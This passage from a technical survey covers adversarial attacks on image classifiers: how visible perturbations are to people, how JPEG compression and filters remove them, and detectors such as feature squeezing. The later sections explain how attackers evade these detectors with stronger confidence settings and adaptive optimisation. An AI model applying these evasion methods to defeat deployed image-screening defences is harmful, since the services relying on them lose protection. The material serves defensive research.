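In a separate test, participants labelled 25 clean images and 25 attacked with the newer version of M-Attack. They called 42% of the attacked images perturbed at a budget of 16, and 27.4% at a budget of eight. Their accuracy on clean images also fell at the smaller budget. The figures for attacked images are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people called a clean image perturbed, because someone who answers "clean" whenever in doubt will miss most perturbations, including some they half noticed.

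Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, criticise earlier human studies of adversarial images for leaving out attention checks, effect sizes or a prior calculation of how many participants they needed. Their own experiments, with 346 participants screened for colour blindness, tested six attacks that change colours or use image generators instead of limiting the perturbation's norm. All six failed the test for imperceptibility. Dropping the norm limit therefore doesn't guarantee a natural-looking image.

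None of these studies directly compares minimal and fixed-step attacks at the settings attackers normally use. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) compares FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but only on one photograph of a giant panda, and with an edge detector instead of human viewers. PGD preserved the edges best. A proper comparison would run each attack at its usual settings on the same photographs and against the same classifier, save the results as ordinary image files, and ask people which ones had been altered.

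### Influence without a visible change of object

People can also respond to a perturbation that doesn't change what they think the picture shows. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, attacks had pushed the two versions towards different wrong classes. A participant might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat.

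With a budget of two grey levels, participants chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the named class 52% of the time. This was barely above chance, but with 389 participants it was statistically reliable. The effect grew as the budget rose to 16 grey levels. A neural network not used to make the perturbations agreed with the attack 85.3% of the time at the smallest budget.

This measures influence on people's choices, so it can't be read as a detection rate. Participants had to choose one of two pictures, and nobody asked them whether either looked altered. Even with perturbations of 16 grey levels, people made few mistakes when they classified single images. But the results suggest that a perturbation can be too small to change the label a person gives and still register in their visual system.

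### Magnifying a perturbation from one image

If someone has the original, subtracting it from the attacked copy reveals the perturbation, however faint. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a person could find it with only the attacked copy, and devised a way of magnifying it. For each pixel value *x*, their method computes

(*x* − μ) / (βσ + (1 − β)σ_image),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding area, σ_image is the standard deviation of the whole picture, and β is 0.8. The local averages come from a bilateral filter, which gives more weight to pixels of similar colour so that it doesn't blur across edges.

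Subtracting μ removes the broad shapes and colours, and the division enlarges what remains, most strongly in flat areas. Suppose σ_image is 50. The divisor is 10.8 in a patch of sky where σ is 1, and 42 in gravel where σ is 40. A ripple of one grey level comes out nearly four times as strong in the sky as in the gravel, and a natural photograph should be smooth in the sky.

Magnification exposed the perturbations of FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on the one photograph shown. Viewers may not notice DeepFool's perturbations at normal contrast, but simple processing can still reveal their pattern, unless rounding removed it when the file was saved.

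Zhang and colleagues also built a version of Carlini-Wagner meant to keep the perturbation hidden when the image is magnified. At every iteration, it smooths the perturbation between neighbouring pixels that have similar colours in the original. The perturbation can still change sharply at an edge or within a texture, but it stays smooth in areas of even colour, such as a plain wall. In one example, the perturbation had an L2 norm of 4.59, compared with 3.64 for ordinary Carlini-Wagner, yet they describe it as totally invisible even when magnified. This is their own judgment, as they ran no test with viewers. They also caution that an algorithm might find statistical traces where a person sees nothing.

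On average, the smoothed attack produced smaller perturbations than the original attack, 3.00 against 4.91 on Inception-v3, with about the same success rate. An extra constraint can't reduce the true minimum, so the original attack must have stopped well above it. This is another sign that the Carlini-Wagner perturbation sizes in that study are too large.

### Minimal perturbations that anyone can see

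If an image is far from the nearest decision boundary, even the smallest perturbation that changes its classification is large. Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the image, which is why Bonnet and colleagues needed visible perturbations to attack an adversarially trained network.

An attack with a fixed budget of one grey level stays practically invisible against any classifier, but it fails more often against a robust one. A minimal attack keeps its success rate but needs a larger perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of Inception-v3 trained on FGSM images, the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 1.80 to 3.89 for PGD and from 4.91 to 6.43 for Carlini-Wagner. FGSM's success rate fell from 97% against the ordinary network to 6%.

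Enlarging a minimal perturbation can change what the picture shows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied DeepFool perturbations of handwritten digits by factors of up to three and used the results as training images, which made the network less robust. They suggest that the enlarged perturbations had changed some of the digits, and show a 1 that turns into a 7. The network's answer of "7" would then no longer be clearly wrong.

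## Removal by compression, smoothing and noise when the attacker does not expect it

JPEG compression, blurring and other common filters change an image more than rounding does, so they can remove larger perturbations, but they also remove some of the image's detail. An attack often loses most of its effect when the attacker did not expect the filter, but *Keep It Real* recounts that an attacker who plans for JPEG can bypass it.

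### How JPEG removes detail

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe four steps:

1. **Colour conversion.** The program replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value and two colour values, called chroma.
2. **Chroma subsampling.** It stores the chroma at a lower resolution, typically one value for each square of four pixels.
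3. **Cosine transform.** It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 values and rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. The weights are called coefficients.
4. **Quantisation.** It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Opening the file multiplies that number by the step again. Finer patterns generally have larger steps, and a lower quality setting enlarges the steps.

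JPEG compression at quality 75 can erase a small change to a greyscale block. In widely used software, the quantization step at this setting is 50 for the finest pattern and 8 for the block's average brightness. Suppose the finest pattern's coefficient is 4 in the clean block, and an attack adds a checkerboard of plus and minus two grey levels. This raises the coefficient by about 13, to 17. Dividing by 50 gives 0.08 for the clean block and 0.34 for the attacked one. Both round to 0, so the blocks no longer differ in this pattern.

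If the attack instead brightens the whole block by two grey levels, the perturbation has the same L2 norm but survives compression intact, because it raises the average-brightness coefficient by 16, which is exactly two quantization steps.

Quantisation can also enlarge a change. If the clean coefficient of the finest pattern had been 20, then with a step of 50 it would have rounded to 0 and the attacked coefficient of 33 would have rounded to 50, so compression would have turned a change of 13 into one of 50.

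In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) calculated how large the quantisation step must be to guarantee that compression removes a perturbation. A perturbation with an L-infinity norm of ε changes each DCT coefficient by at most 8ε. If the clean coefficients are already whole multiples of the step, any step larger than 16ε restores every attacked coefficient to its clean value. For a perturbation of two grey levels, the step must exceed 32. In tests with five FGSM budgets, the step at which the defence became fully effective closely matched this formula.

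The condition on the clean coefficients is hard to meet, because the defender has to compress the image coarsely before the attacker gets it. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this inside the camera and then compressing again before classification. Compressing twice gave an average accuracy of about 91% across six attacks, compared with 56% for compressing only after the attack. A website that accepts users' photographs can do only the second compression.

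### Other simple filters

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values in a small window, often 3 by 3. It removes isolated extremes and keeps straight edges sharp, but it erases thin lines. It can do little to weaken a sign-based perturbation. In a flat patch of value 100, an FGSM attack with a budget of 4 leaves only values of 96 and 104, so the median of any nine is also 96 or 104, and the speckle changes pattern without becoming fainter. A blur that averages the same nine values would cut random speckle from four grey levels to about 1.3.

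Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation denoising produces an image that resembles the input but has lower total variation. Speckle adds a difference at nearly every pixel, while the edge of a roof adds differences only along its length, so denoising flattens speckle first. Guo and colleagues used a version that discards a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the image from the rest.

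Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values more coarsely. With three bits, each value takes one of eight levels about 36 apart. A change from 100 to 104 disappears because both values become 109. A change from 90 to 92 crosses a rounding threshold, so the values become 73 and 109.

Shrinking an image and enlarging it again averages neighbouring pixels, much as a blur does. Cropping and rescaling also shifts the perturbation relative to the pixel grid the attacker computed it for. Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of each image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the classifier's predictions.

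Adding noise leaves the adversarial perturbation in place, and random changes are an inefficient way to move an image back across the classifier's decision boundary. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, recorded the change that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled it randomly across the pixels, and added the shuffled version to the attacked image instead. On FGSM images altered by at most one grey level per pixel, real compression raised accuracy from 23% to 48%, while the equally large shuffled change lowered it to 7%. JPEG's effect therefore depends on where and in which direction it changes the image, as well as on how much.

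### What JPEG does to each attack

Dziugaite and colleagues used OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, and JPEG at quality 75. The network classified 58% of clean images correctly.

| FGSM budget (grey levels) | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

They wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed the small perturbations. Quantisation partly explains it. If the signs of an FGSM perturbation vary roughly at random from pixel to pixel in a greyscale image, each coefficient changes by a random amount with standard deviation ε. The smallest brightness step at quality 75 is 5, so quantisation removes any change below 2.5 where the clean coefficient is zero. With ε = 1, only about 1% of changes are larger than that. With ε = 10, about 80% survive where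 the step is 5, and about 1% where it is 50. A large perturbation therefore loses its finest detail but keeps much of the rest.

Far milder compression removed DeepFool's perturbations. When Das and colleagues applied JPEG to attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2017, DeepFool's success rate fell most steeply at quality 100, where quantisation is extremely light. They noted that JPEG subsamples chroma at every quality setting and hypothesised that DeepFool changes chroma much more than brightness.

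Rounding may also be a cause. Saving an image as a JPEG at any quality rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, and rounding alone undid most DeepFool attacks in Bu and colleagues' tests. Saving the same attacked images as PNG files, which also rounds the values but keeps full colour resolution, would help separate the two causes.

The largest comparison is in the 2018 paper *SHIELD*, in which Das and colleagues attacked a ResNet-v2 50 network using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the network's accuracy after each kind of preprocessing. Both fixed-step attacks used ε = 4.

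| Preprocessing | Clean | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 60.1% | 51.1% |
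| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 58.5% | 58.1% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 49.7% |
| Total variation denoising, mild | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 59.6% | 47.1% |
| Total variation denoising, strong | 69.1% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 62.4% | 53.6% |

JPEG compression at quality 100 recovered 98% of the accuracy lost to DeepFool. With every filter in the table, accuracy on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images was within a percentage point of accuracy on clean images put through the same filter. The filters had removed almost all of the attacks' effect, and most of the remaining loss came from the filters themselves. Heavier compression therefore only lowered accuracy on these images.

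Heavier compression improved accuracy on I-FGSM images until quality 30, where accuracy peaked at 62.5%, recovering about 81% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Compression recovered less accuracy against both I-FGSM and FGSM as ε rose. With a version of the defence that used several retrained networks, accuracy on FGSM images fell from 66% at ε = 2 to 49% at ε = 8.

Chroma subsampling could plausibly explain the I-FGSM result at quality 100 as well as the DeepFool result. Accuracy on I-FGSM images rose from 7.5% to 52.5%, although quantisation at this setting is very light and rounding alone should do little to changes of up to four grey levels.

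### Whether perturbations are high-frequency

Researchers often explain JPEG's success by saying that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine, high-frequency detail. Das and colleagues say this of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations in the *SHIELD* paper. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, conclude that compression works mainly because it suppresses high frequencies. They inferred this from the classifier's accuracy after compression and did not analyse the frequencies in the perturbations.

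Liu and colleagues analysed FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost evenly over all of JPEG's 64 patterns. They argue that standard JPEG is better suited to human vision than to removing perturbations, because it preserves the coarse patterns, which contain part of the perturbation, and discards fine patterns that a neural network may need. On their MobileNet, a small network for phones, FGSM still succeeded 62% of the time after compression at quality 50, and the compression lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points.

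They then designed different quantisation steps, using 20 for the 15 patterns that vary most in ordinary images and 30 for the other 49. Compressing once with these steps raised accuracy to 35% on I-FGSM images and 63% on DeepFool images, compared with 9% on both for JPEG at quality 90. Clean accuracy was 68.5% with the new steps, 69% with JPEG and 69.5% with neither. The test used only 100 images per attack. Some of the gain must come from heavier compression, because the new steps are coarser than those of quality 90 for nearly every pattern, but the small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the distribution of the steps matters too.

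A frequency filter can remove a larger share of the perturbation's energy than of the picture's even when the perturbation is spread evenly across frequencies. Of the 64 patterns, 48 lie outside the coarsest 4 by 4. Erasing those 48 would remove three-quarters of an evenly spread perturbation's energy, but much less of a typical photograph's, because most of a photograph's energy is in the coarse patterns.

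Wang, Wang and Yin (2019), in *An Efficient Pre-processing Method to Eliminate Adversarial Effects*, flipped attacked images from left to right. The result is harder to explain by frequency, because a flip changes no pixel value and leaves fine patterns as fine as they were. They also tried WebP, a newer compression format than JPEG, at qualities between 60 and 80. The table shows how often Inception-v3 correctly labelled images that had previously fooled it. The I-FGSM attacks had budgets of about five and eight grey levels.

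| Attack | WebP | Mirror flip | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, smaller budget | 48.5% | 76.7% | 85.3% |
| I-FGSM, larger budget | 48.2% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| DeepFool | 74.5% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 81.6% | 79.6% | 89.8% |

After a flip, the network still correctly classified 94.7% of the clean images it had classified correctly before, but it probably responds differently to speckle when the speckle is mirrored. If so, a perturbation computed for one orientation would lose much of its effect in the other. JPEG compression and resizing may work partly by causing the same kind of mismatch, as well as by removing detail.

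### Size, direction and number of steps

In the *SHIELD* test, preprocessing removed minimal perturbations more easily than fixed-step ones, possibly because the minimal ones were much smaller. Relative to the image, the fixed-step I-FGSM perturbations had an L2 norm 21 times that of the Carlini-Wagner ones and 27 times that of the DeepFool ones. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner images also lay close to the decision boundary.

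Guo and colleagues scaled up the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations, so the difference in size was smaller in their tests. Averaging the network's predictions over random crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, compared with 76% for the network on clean ones. Total variation minimisation and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs were each 30% to 40% accurate against all four attacks. No defence in these tests came close to the almost complete recovery in the *SHIELD* table.

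Scaling increases both size and depth, so this comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that DeepFool's direction alone doesn't make a perturbation easy to remove.

An attack's settings can matter more than the choice of attack. In Liu and colleagues' test, JPEG at quality 90 raised accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images from 10% to 68%, but accuracy on DeepFool images went from 11% to 9%. In the *SHIELD* test, the same quality setting had removed nearly all of DeepFool's effect. A DeepFool overshoot much larger than the usual 0.02 would produce this difference, although the different network and the small number of images may also have contributed.

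Among fixed-step attacks, perturbations from FGSM survived printing and photographing better than those from iterative attacks in a test by Kurakin and colleagues. The researchers did not carefully control the lighting, angle or distance, and a program cropped each picture using QR codes printed in the corners of the page. This process blurs an image, shifts it slightly and changes its colours.

In other tests too, preprocessing restored more accuracy on I-FGSM images than on FGSM images. In the *SHIELD* table, FGSM did less damage than I-FGSM before preprocessing, yet accuracy after every filter was lower on the FGSM images. The FGSM perturbations were only 12% larger in L2 norm. Aydemir and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 images and compressed them with JPEG by varying amounts. At the best setting for each attack, accuracy rose from 1.6% to 45% on I-FGSM images with a budget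 of 15, but only from 27% to 36% on FGSM images with a budget of 20.

A likely reason is that the iterative attack corrects its direction at every step and so fits its perturbation to the network's response to one exact image. Kurakin and colleagues describe the iterative perturbations as much finer than FGSM's. FGSM makes one crude change to nearly every pixel value, which may depend less on exact values that printing or compression will alter. Selection could also contribute, because the destruction rate counts only images on which the attack succeeded. FGSM succeeds on fewer images, perhaps mainly those that are easiest to push well past the decision boundary.

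Aydemir and colleagues also found that larger perturbations needed heavier compression. They measured compression by PSNR, which is lower for heavier compression. For FGSM, the best JPEG setting was 28 decibels at a budget of 5, 25 at a budget of 10, and 23, the heaviest setting tested, at a budget of 20. An iterative perturbation with a large budget can resist light compression. At 31 decibels, the mildest setting, accuracy on I-FGSM images was still only 3%.

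The simple account holds fairly well for attacks at their usual settings, mostly because minimal perturbations at those settings are tiny and leave images close to the decision boundary. It is a poor guide to how enlarged DeepFool perturbations behave or how FGSM and I-FGSM differ. The mirror flip even repaired more I-FGSM images at the smaller budget than DeepFool images, the reverse of the expected order.

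### The cost in clean accuracy

The first column of the *SHIELD* table shows how each filter affects accuracy on unattacked images. JPEG compression lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at quality 90 and by 7.9 at quality 20. A 3 by 3 median filter lowered it by 4.5 points and a 5 by 5 filter by 17.1. JPEG was also the fastest of these methods, processing all 50,000 images in under two minutes, at least 14 times as fast as the median filter and 22 times as fast as total variation denoising.

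If every attack is I-FGSM with ε = 4, compression at quality 90 gives better overall accuracy than no preprocessing once about 1.6% of images are attacked. Going from quality 90 down to quality 30 raises accuracy on attacked images by another 7.3 points but lowers it on clean ones by 4.8, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 39% of images are attacked. Few services are attacked that often, so light compression is usually the better choice, even though heavier compression gives higher accuracy on attacked images.

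Heavy compression can also be harmful on attacked images. In the 2017 tests on CIFAR-10, attack success fell as JPEG quality dropped, then began to rise. Das and colleagues attribute the rise to misclassifications caused by JPEG's own distortions. They saw a smaller effect on photographs of German traffic signs and suggest the cause is the tiny size of CIFAR-10 images, since a single block of 8 by 8 pixels covers a sixteenth of the picture.

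Retraining the network on compressed images, which Das and colleagues call "vaccinating" it, recovers some of the lost accuracy. In 2017 they retrained a CIFAR-10 network at nine quality settings from 100 down to 20. The version retrained at quality 20 did best on images compressed to quality 20 and worst on those at quality 100. The network had adapted to a particular amount of distortion, so a defender needs to know the quality setting in advance or combine several networks.

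They combined all nine, letting each vote on nine compressed copies of the image, for 81 votes in total.

| Dataset | Images | Original network, no preprocessing | 81 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs | Clean | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs | DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

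Clean accuracy rose slightly on both datasets, so compression doesn't always reduce it if the defender has the compute to run many networks. The FGSM budget was four times as large for the traffic signs as for CIFAR-10, which may explain why accuracy recovered less on the traffic signs.

SHIELD uses four retrained networks and compresses each block of an image at a randomly chosen JPEG quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 72.1% for clean images and 65.6% for I-FGSM images. Without retraining, the JPEG setting that did best against I-FGSM gave 70.1% and 62.5%. Against FGSM, SHIELD reached 59.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best single JPEG setting.

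Some of this gain may come from the change in the network's weights during retraining rather than from adapting to compression. The attacker computed the perturbations for the original network, so they fit the retrained networks less well. Attacking the retrained networks directly would show how much of the gain remains.

### Tests on newer networks

Most of this evidence dates from 2016 to 2019. In 2025, Räber, Plesner and colleagues, in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, tested both families of attack on a ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used images from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and compressed them with JPEG at quality 25. The fixed-step attacks in the table had a budget of eight grey levels.

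| Attack | ResNet50, no JPEG | ResNet50, JPEG | ViT, no JPEG | ViT, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 5.1% | 99.6% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepFool | 44.3% | 99.5% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 88.5% |
| I-FGSM | 4.0% | 98.5% | 0.6% | 56.5% |
| PGD | 3.7% | 98.6% | 0.8% | 64.6% |

JPEG again removed nearly all the effect of the minimal attacks. It worked almost as well against I-FGSM and PGD on the ResNet50, but the ViT still misclassified more than a third of those images. A quality setting that works well for one network can fail for another. At quality 75, which Dziugaite and colleagues had used, accuracy on I-FGSM images was 82% for the ResNet50 and 3% for the ViT.

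FGSM caused few errors on either network, but those errors were relatively hard to correct. On the ViT, JPEG compression recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to FGSM, compared with 56% for I-FGSM and 64% for PGD.

Räber and colleagues also tested two neural-network compression programs, HiFiC and ELIC. On I-FGSM images with the same budget, these raised the ViT's accuracy to 98% and 97%, compared with 56.5% for JPEG. But they also compressed the images much more, to about 0.15 bits per pixel compared with JPEG's 0.78. At JPEG quality 10, which takes 0.48 bits per pixel, the ViT's accuracy rose to 92.5% on the attacked images and was still 99.2% on clean ones. Much of the neural programs' apparent advantage may therefore come from compressing harder.

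Tests on the ten easy classes understate how much such heavy compression reduces accuracy on clean images. On 1,000 images from all thousand classes, where both networks start at about 80% accuracy, every kind of compression lowered clean accuracy more noticeably, especially for the ResNet50. The methods ranked in broadly the same order.

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) found preprocessing less effective in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*. They tested six simple filters against FGSM on a ResNet50 and on two networks for small devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. At the smallest perturbation budget, the best filter undid 52% of successful attacks on the ResNet50, 26% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. They conclude that the design of the smaller networks makes preprocessing fail.

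The EfficientNetB0 figure probably reflects a fault in the experiment. Its reported PSNR was 4.56 decibels at every budget, equivalent to an RMS difference of about 150 grey levels between the clean and attacked images. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude the network from their comparison of image quality. If the attacked images reached the network on the wrong scale, no filter could have restored their labels, and the perturbation would not be the cause of the network's 100% error rate under attack.

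The results for the other two networks are more credible but still puzzling. At the smallest budget, about an eighth of a grey level, JPEG at quality 50 repaired only 22% of the attacks on the ResNet50, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues had recovered 71% of the lost accuracy with lighter compression at a budget eight times as large. The study tested one attack on 500 images and three networks, so it is weak evidence that a whole class of designs resists preprocessing, though its results are consistent with Räber and colleagues' finding that success on one network doesn't guarantee success on another.

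## Detection by software

A detector rejects suspicious images instead of trying to repair them. Its detection rate is the share of attacked images it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it rejects. Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject those above a threshold. A lower threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

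Some detectors compare the classifier's predictions before and after preprocessing, because a filter that hardly affects a clean image may undo an attack. Others look for statistical traces of an attack in the pixels, in the balance of fine and coarse patterns, or in the activations (the numbers that the network's inner layers compute). A very simple version checks for non-integer pixel values. Detectors can also add random noise to the image and measure how much the classifier's scores change.

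### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare predictions before and after simple filters, which they call squeezers. The method has four steps:

1. The classifier reads the image and returns a probability for each class.
2. Each squeezer makes a simplified copy, and the classifier reads that too.
3. For each copy, the program adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The result lies between 0 and 2.
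4. The program takes the largest result as the image's score and rejects the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives an attacked image of a teapot probabilities of 0.05 for "teapot", 0.90 for "helmet" and 0.05 for "bowl". After a median filter, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The absolute differences are 0.80, 0.80 and 0, which add up to a score of 1.6. If the filter changes the probabilities for a clean image of a teapot from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the score is only 0.1.

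Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. For colour images, they combined rounding to five bits, a 2 by 2 median filter and non-local means, which averages similar patches even when they are some distance apart. The table shows how often this combination caught attacks by someone who did not know about it. The Carlini-Wagner attacks targeted either the class numbered after the true one or the class the network considered least likely.

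| Images | Rejected, CIFAR-10 | Rejected, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, next class | 100% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, least likely class | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Each detection rate comes from only about 50 images, so the gap between BIM and DeepFool on ImageNet could be due to chance. Overall, the fixed-step attacks are still harder to detect, as the removal tests would suggest. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escape detection more often because they make larger changes, while the squeezers are better suited to small ones.

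DeepFool may escape detection more often than Carlini-Wagner because it often produced unconfident mistakes, even though Xu and colleagues had set the attacks to produce confident ones where possible. Suppose the classifier gives "helmet" a probability of *p* and "teapot" the rest, and a filter restores "teapot" with complete certainty. The score is then 2*p*. An image on the decision boundary has *p* = 0.5 and scores 1, which is below the thresholds of 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet, so the detector would accept it even though the filter had fully corrected the classification.

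The results for the median filter alone fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 83% of DeepFool images correctly after filtering, but the detector built on the filter caught only 72%. For the next-class Carlini-Wagner attack, the figures were 87% and 98%. A perturbation that leaves an image close to the boundary is thus easier to remove, but its removal can also be harder to detect. A separate confidence check could catch such images, but it would also reject clean images that the network classifies with low confidence.

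### False alarms

If 100 of 100,000 images carried a successful attack, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch about 85 of them and reject about 4,900 clean images, so one rejection in 59 would be correct. Xu and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1.28%. The detection rate fell to 62%, so the detector would catch 62 of the 100 attacks and reject about 1,280 clean images.

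These numbers are discouraging for a filter that automatically rejects images, but a flag can also prompt a closer look. Xu and colleagues suggest that an online service could use detection to identify malicious customers before they find an image that works. Their CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22% of failed attacks, but this figure is uncertain because very few attacks failed. If it held, and each result were independent, ten failed attempts would produce 2.2 flags on average, compared with 0.5 for ten clean images. Repeated flags from one account would be better evidence of an attack than a single flag.

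### Evading the squeezers with a stronger attack

An attacker can evade feature squeezing without modelling the filters. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran ordinary attacks at stronger settings against Xu and colleagues' detectors, keeping the same thresholds. For Carlini-Wagner, they raised the confidence margin κ above 10, the value used in the original tests. The table shows how many of 100 CIFAR-10 images fooled the classifier and passed the detector, and the average size of the changes, converted to grey levels.

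| κ | Success, any wrong class | RMS change | Success, least likely class | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 1.3 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 78% | 3.3 | 6% | 4.6 |
| 50 | 96% | 6.5 | 94% | 9.8 |
| 70 | 100% | 13.0 | 100% | 22.8 |

With a large κ, "helmet" remains by far the most probable class even after the filter removes part of the perturbation. The two sets of probabilities are then nearly the same, so the score is close to zero. Because the detector measures only the difference between them, it accepts the image even though the classifier gets it wrong both with and without the filter.

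I-FGSM aiming for any wrong class also succeeded on all 100 images. The largest change in each image averaged about 18 grey levels, compared with the limit of about two that Xu and colleagues had used. Sharma and Chen describe the distortion as minimal, but this is their own judgment, and an RMS change of 13 grey levels may well be noticeable on a small photograph.

Feature squeezing worked better on MNIST. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 40 evaded the detector 87% of the time, and I-FGSM had to change pixels by about 90% of their full range to evade it every time, which clearly damaged the digits. Rounding every pixel to black or white removes large perturbations but barely changes a clean digit, because handwritten digits are mostly black and white already. Such rounding is too drastic for photographs.

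### Adaptive attacks on feature squeezing

An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that gets both a wrong label and a low detector score. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this with a modified Carlini-Wagner attack on an early version of feature squeezing. The attack used gradients of the classifier's outputs on the original image and a smoothed copy. Colour rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack left it out of the optimisation and checked each candidate against the full detector. It also restarted from several randomly altered copies and kept the smallest perturbation that passed.

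The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tested, with perturbations that had an average L2 norm of 0.601, or an RMS change of about 2.8 grey levels. Fooling just the classifier, without also evading the detector, required a norm of 0.214. The attacked images had an average detection score of 0.168, lower than the clean images' 0.225, so by this measure they looked more normal than the originals.

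He and colleagues needed a larger perturbation, 0.945, to beat colour rounding alone than to beat the full detector. The full detector includes colour rounding and should be at least as hard to beat, so their attack on colour rounding alone probably used a perturbation well above the smallest that would have worked. These figures are better evidence that evasion is possible than of how much extra distortion is needed to evade each filter.

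Xu and colleagues replied with tests on MNIST, where their final detector used a much lower threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. Against this detector, the adaptive attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as success. The attack often made very large changes to the images, and when they limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 of the pixel range, success fell to 1%. Randomly varying the cutoff between black and white reduced the unrestricted success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who optimised against three cutoffs together raised it to 46.5%.

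Their point about size is fair, because an attack with no limit can replace the whole picture. But the tests cover only the dataset that suits feature squeezing best. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) later tested it against adaptive attacks on ImageNet with a large budget, a tenth of the pixel range. At a false-positive rate of 20%, where rejecting images at random would catch 20% of attacks, feature squeezing caught 0.3% of those using PGD's loss and none of those using Carlini and Wagner's.

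### Statistical traces

Other detectors learn to tell adversarial images from clean ones, and He and colleagues describe three. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to separate clean images from attacked ones. Metzen and colleagues also trained a second network, but gave it the activations from the classifier's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues used the classifier's last hidden layer, and estimated how densely the activations of clean images cluster around those of a new image. The classifier may label an attacked image of a teapot "helmet" even though few real helmet images have similar activations.

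Feinman and colleagues also measured the classifier's uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and seeing how much the predictions varied. Yu and colleagues tested a version of the detector that used both measures on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 58.7% of attacks by someone unaware of the detector. Its lowest detection rate against adaptive attacks was 0.9%.

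An attacker can optimise against a learned detector as well as the classifier. He et al. combined the Gong, Metzen and Feinman detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. To attack the combination, they added an "adversarial" class with the score (*D* + 1) · *F*. Here *D* is the detectors' highest score, which is positive when at least one flags the image, and *F* is the classifier's highest logit. If *F* = 10 and *D* = 0.2, the added class scores 12, which is higher than *F*, so the image counts as detected. If *D* = −0.2, it scores 8 and the image passes. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack can then search for an image that is assigned to neither the true class nor the "adversarial" class.

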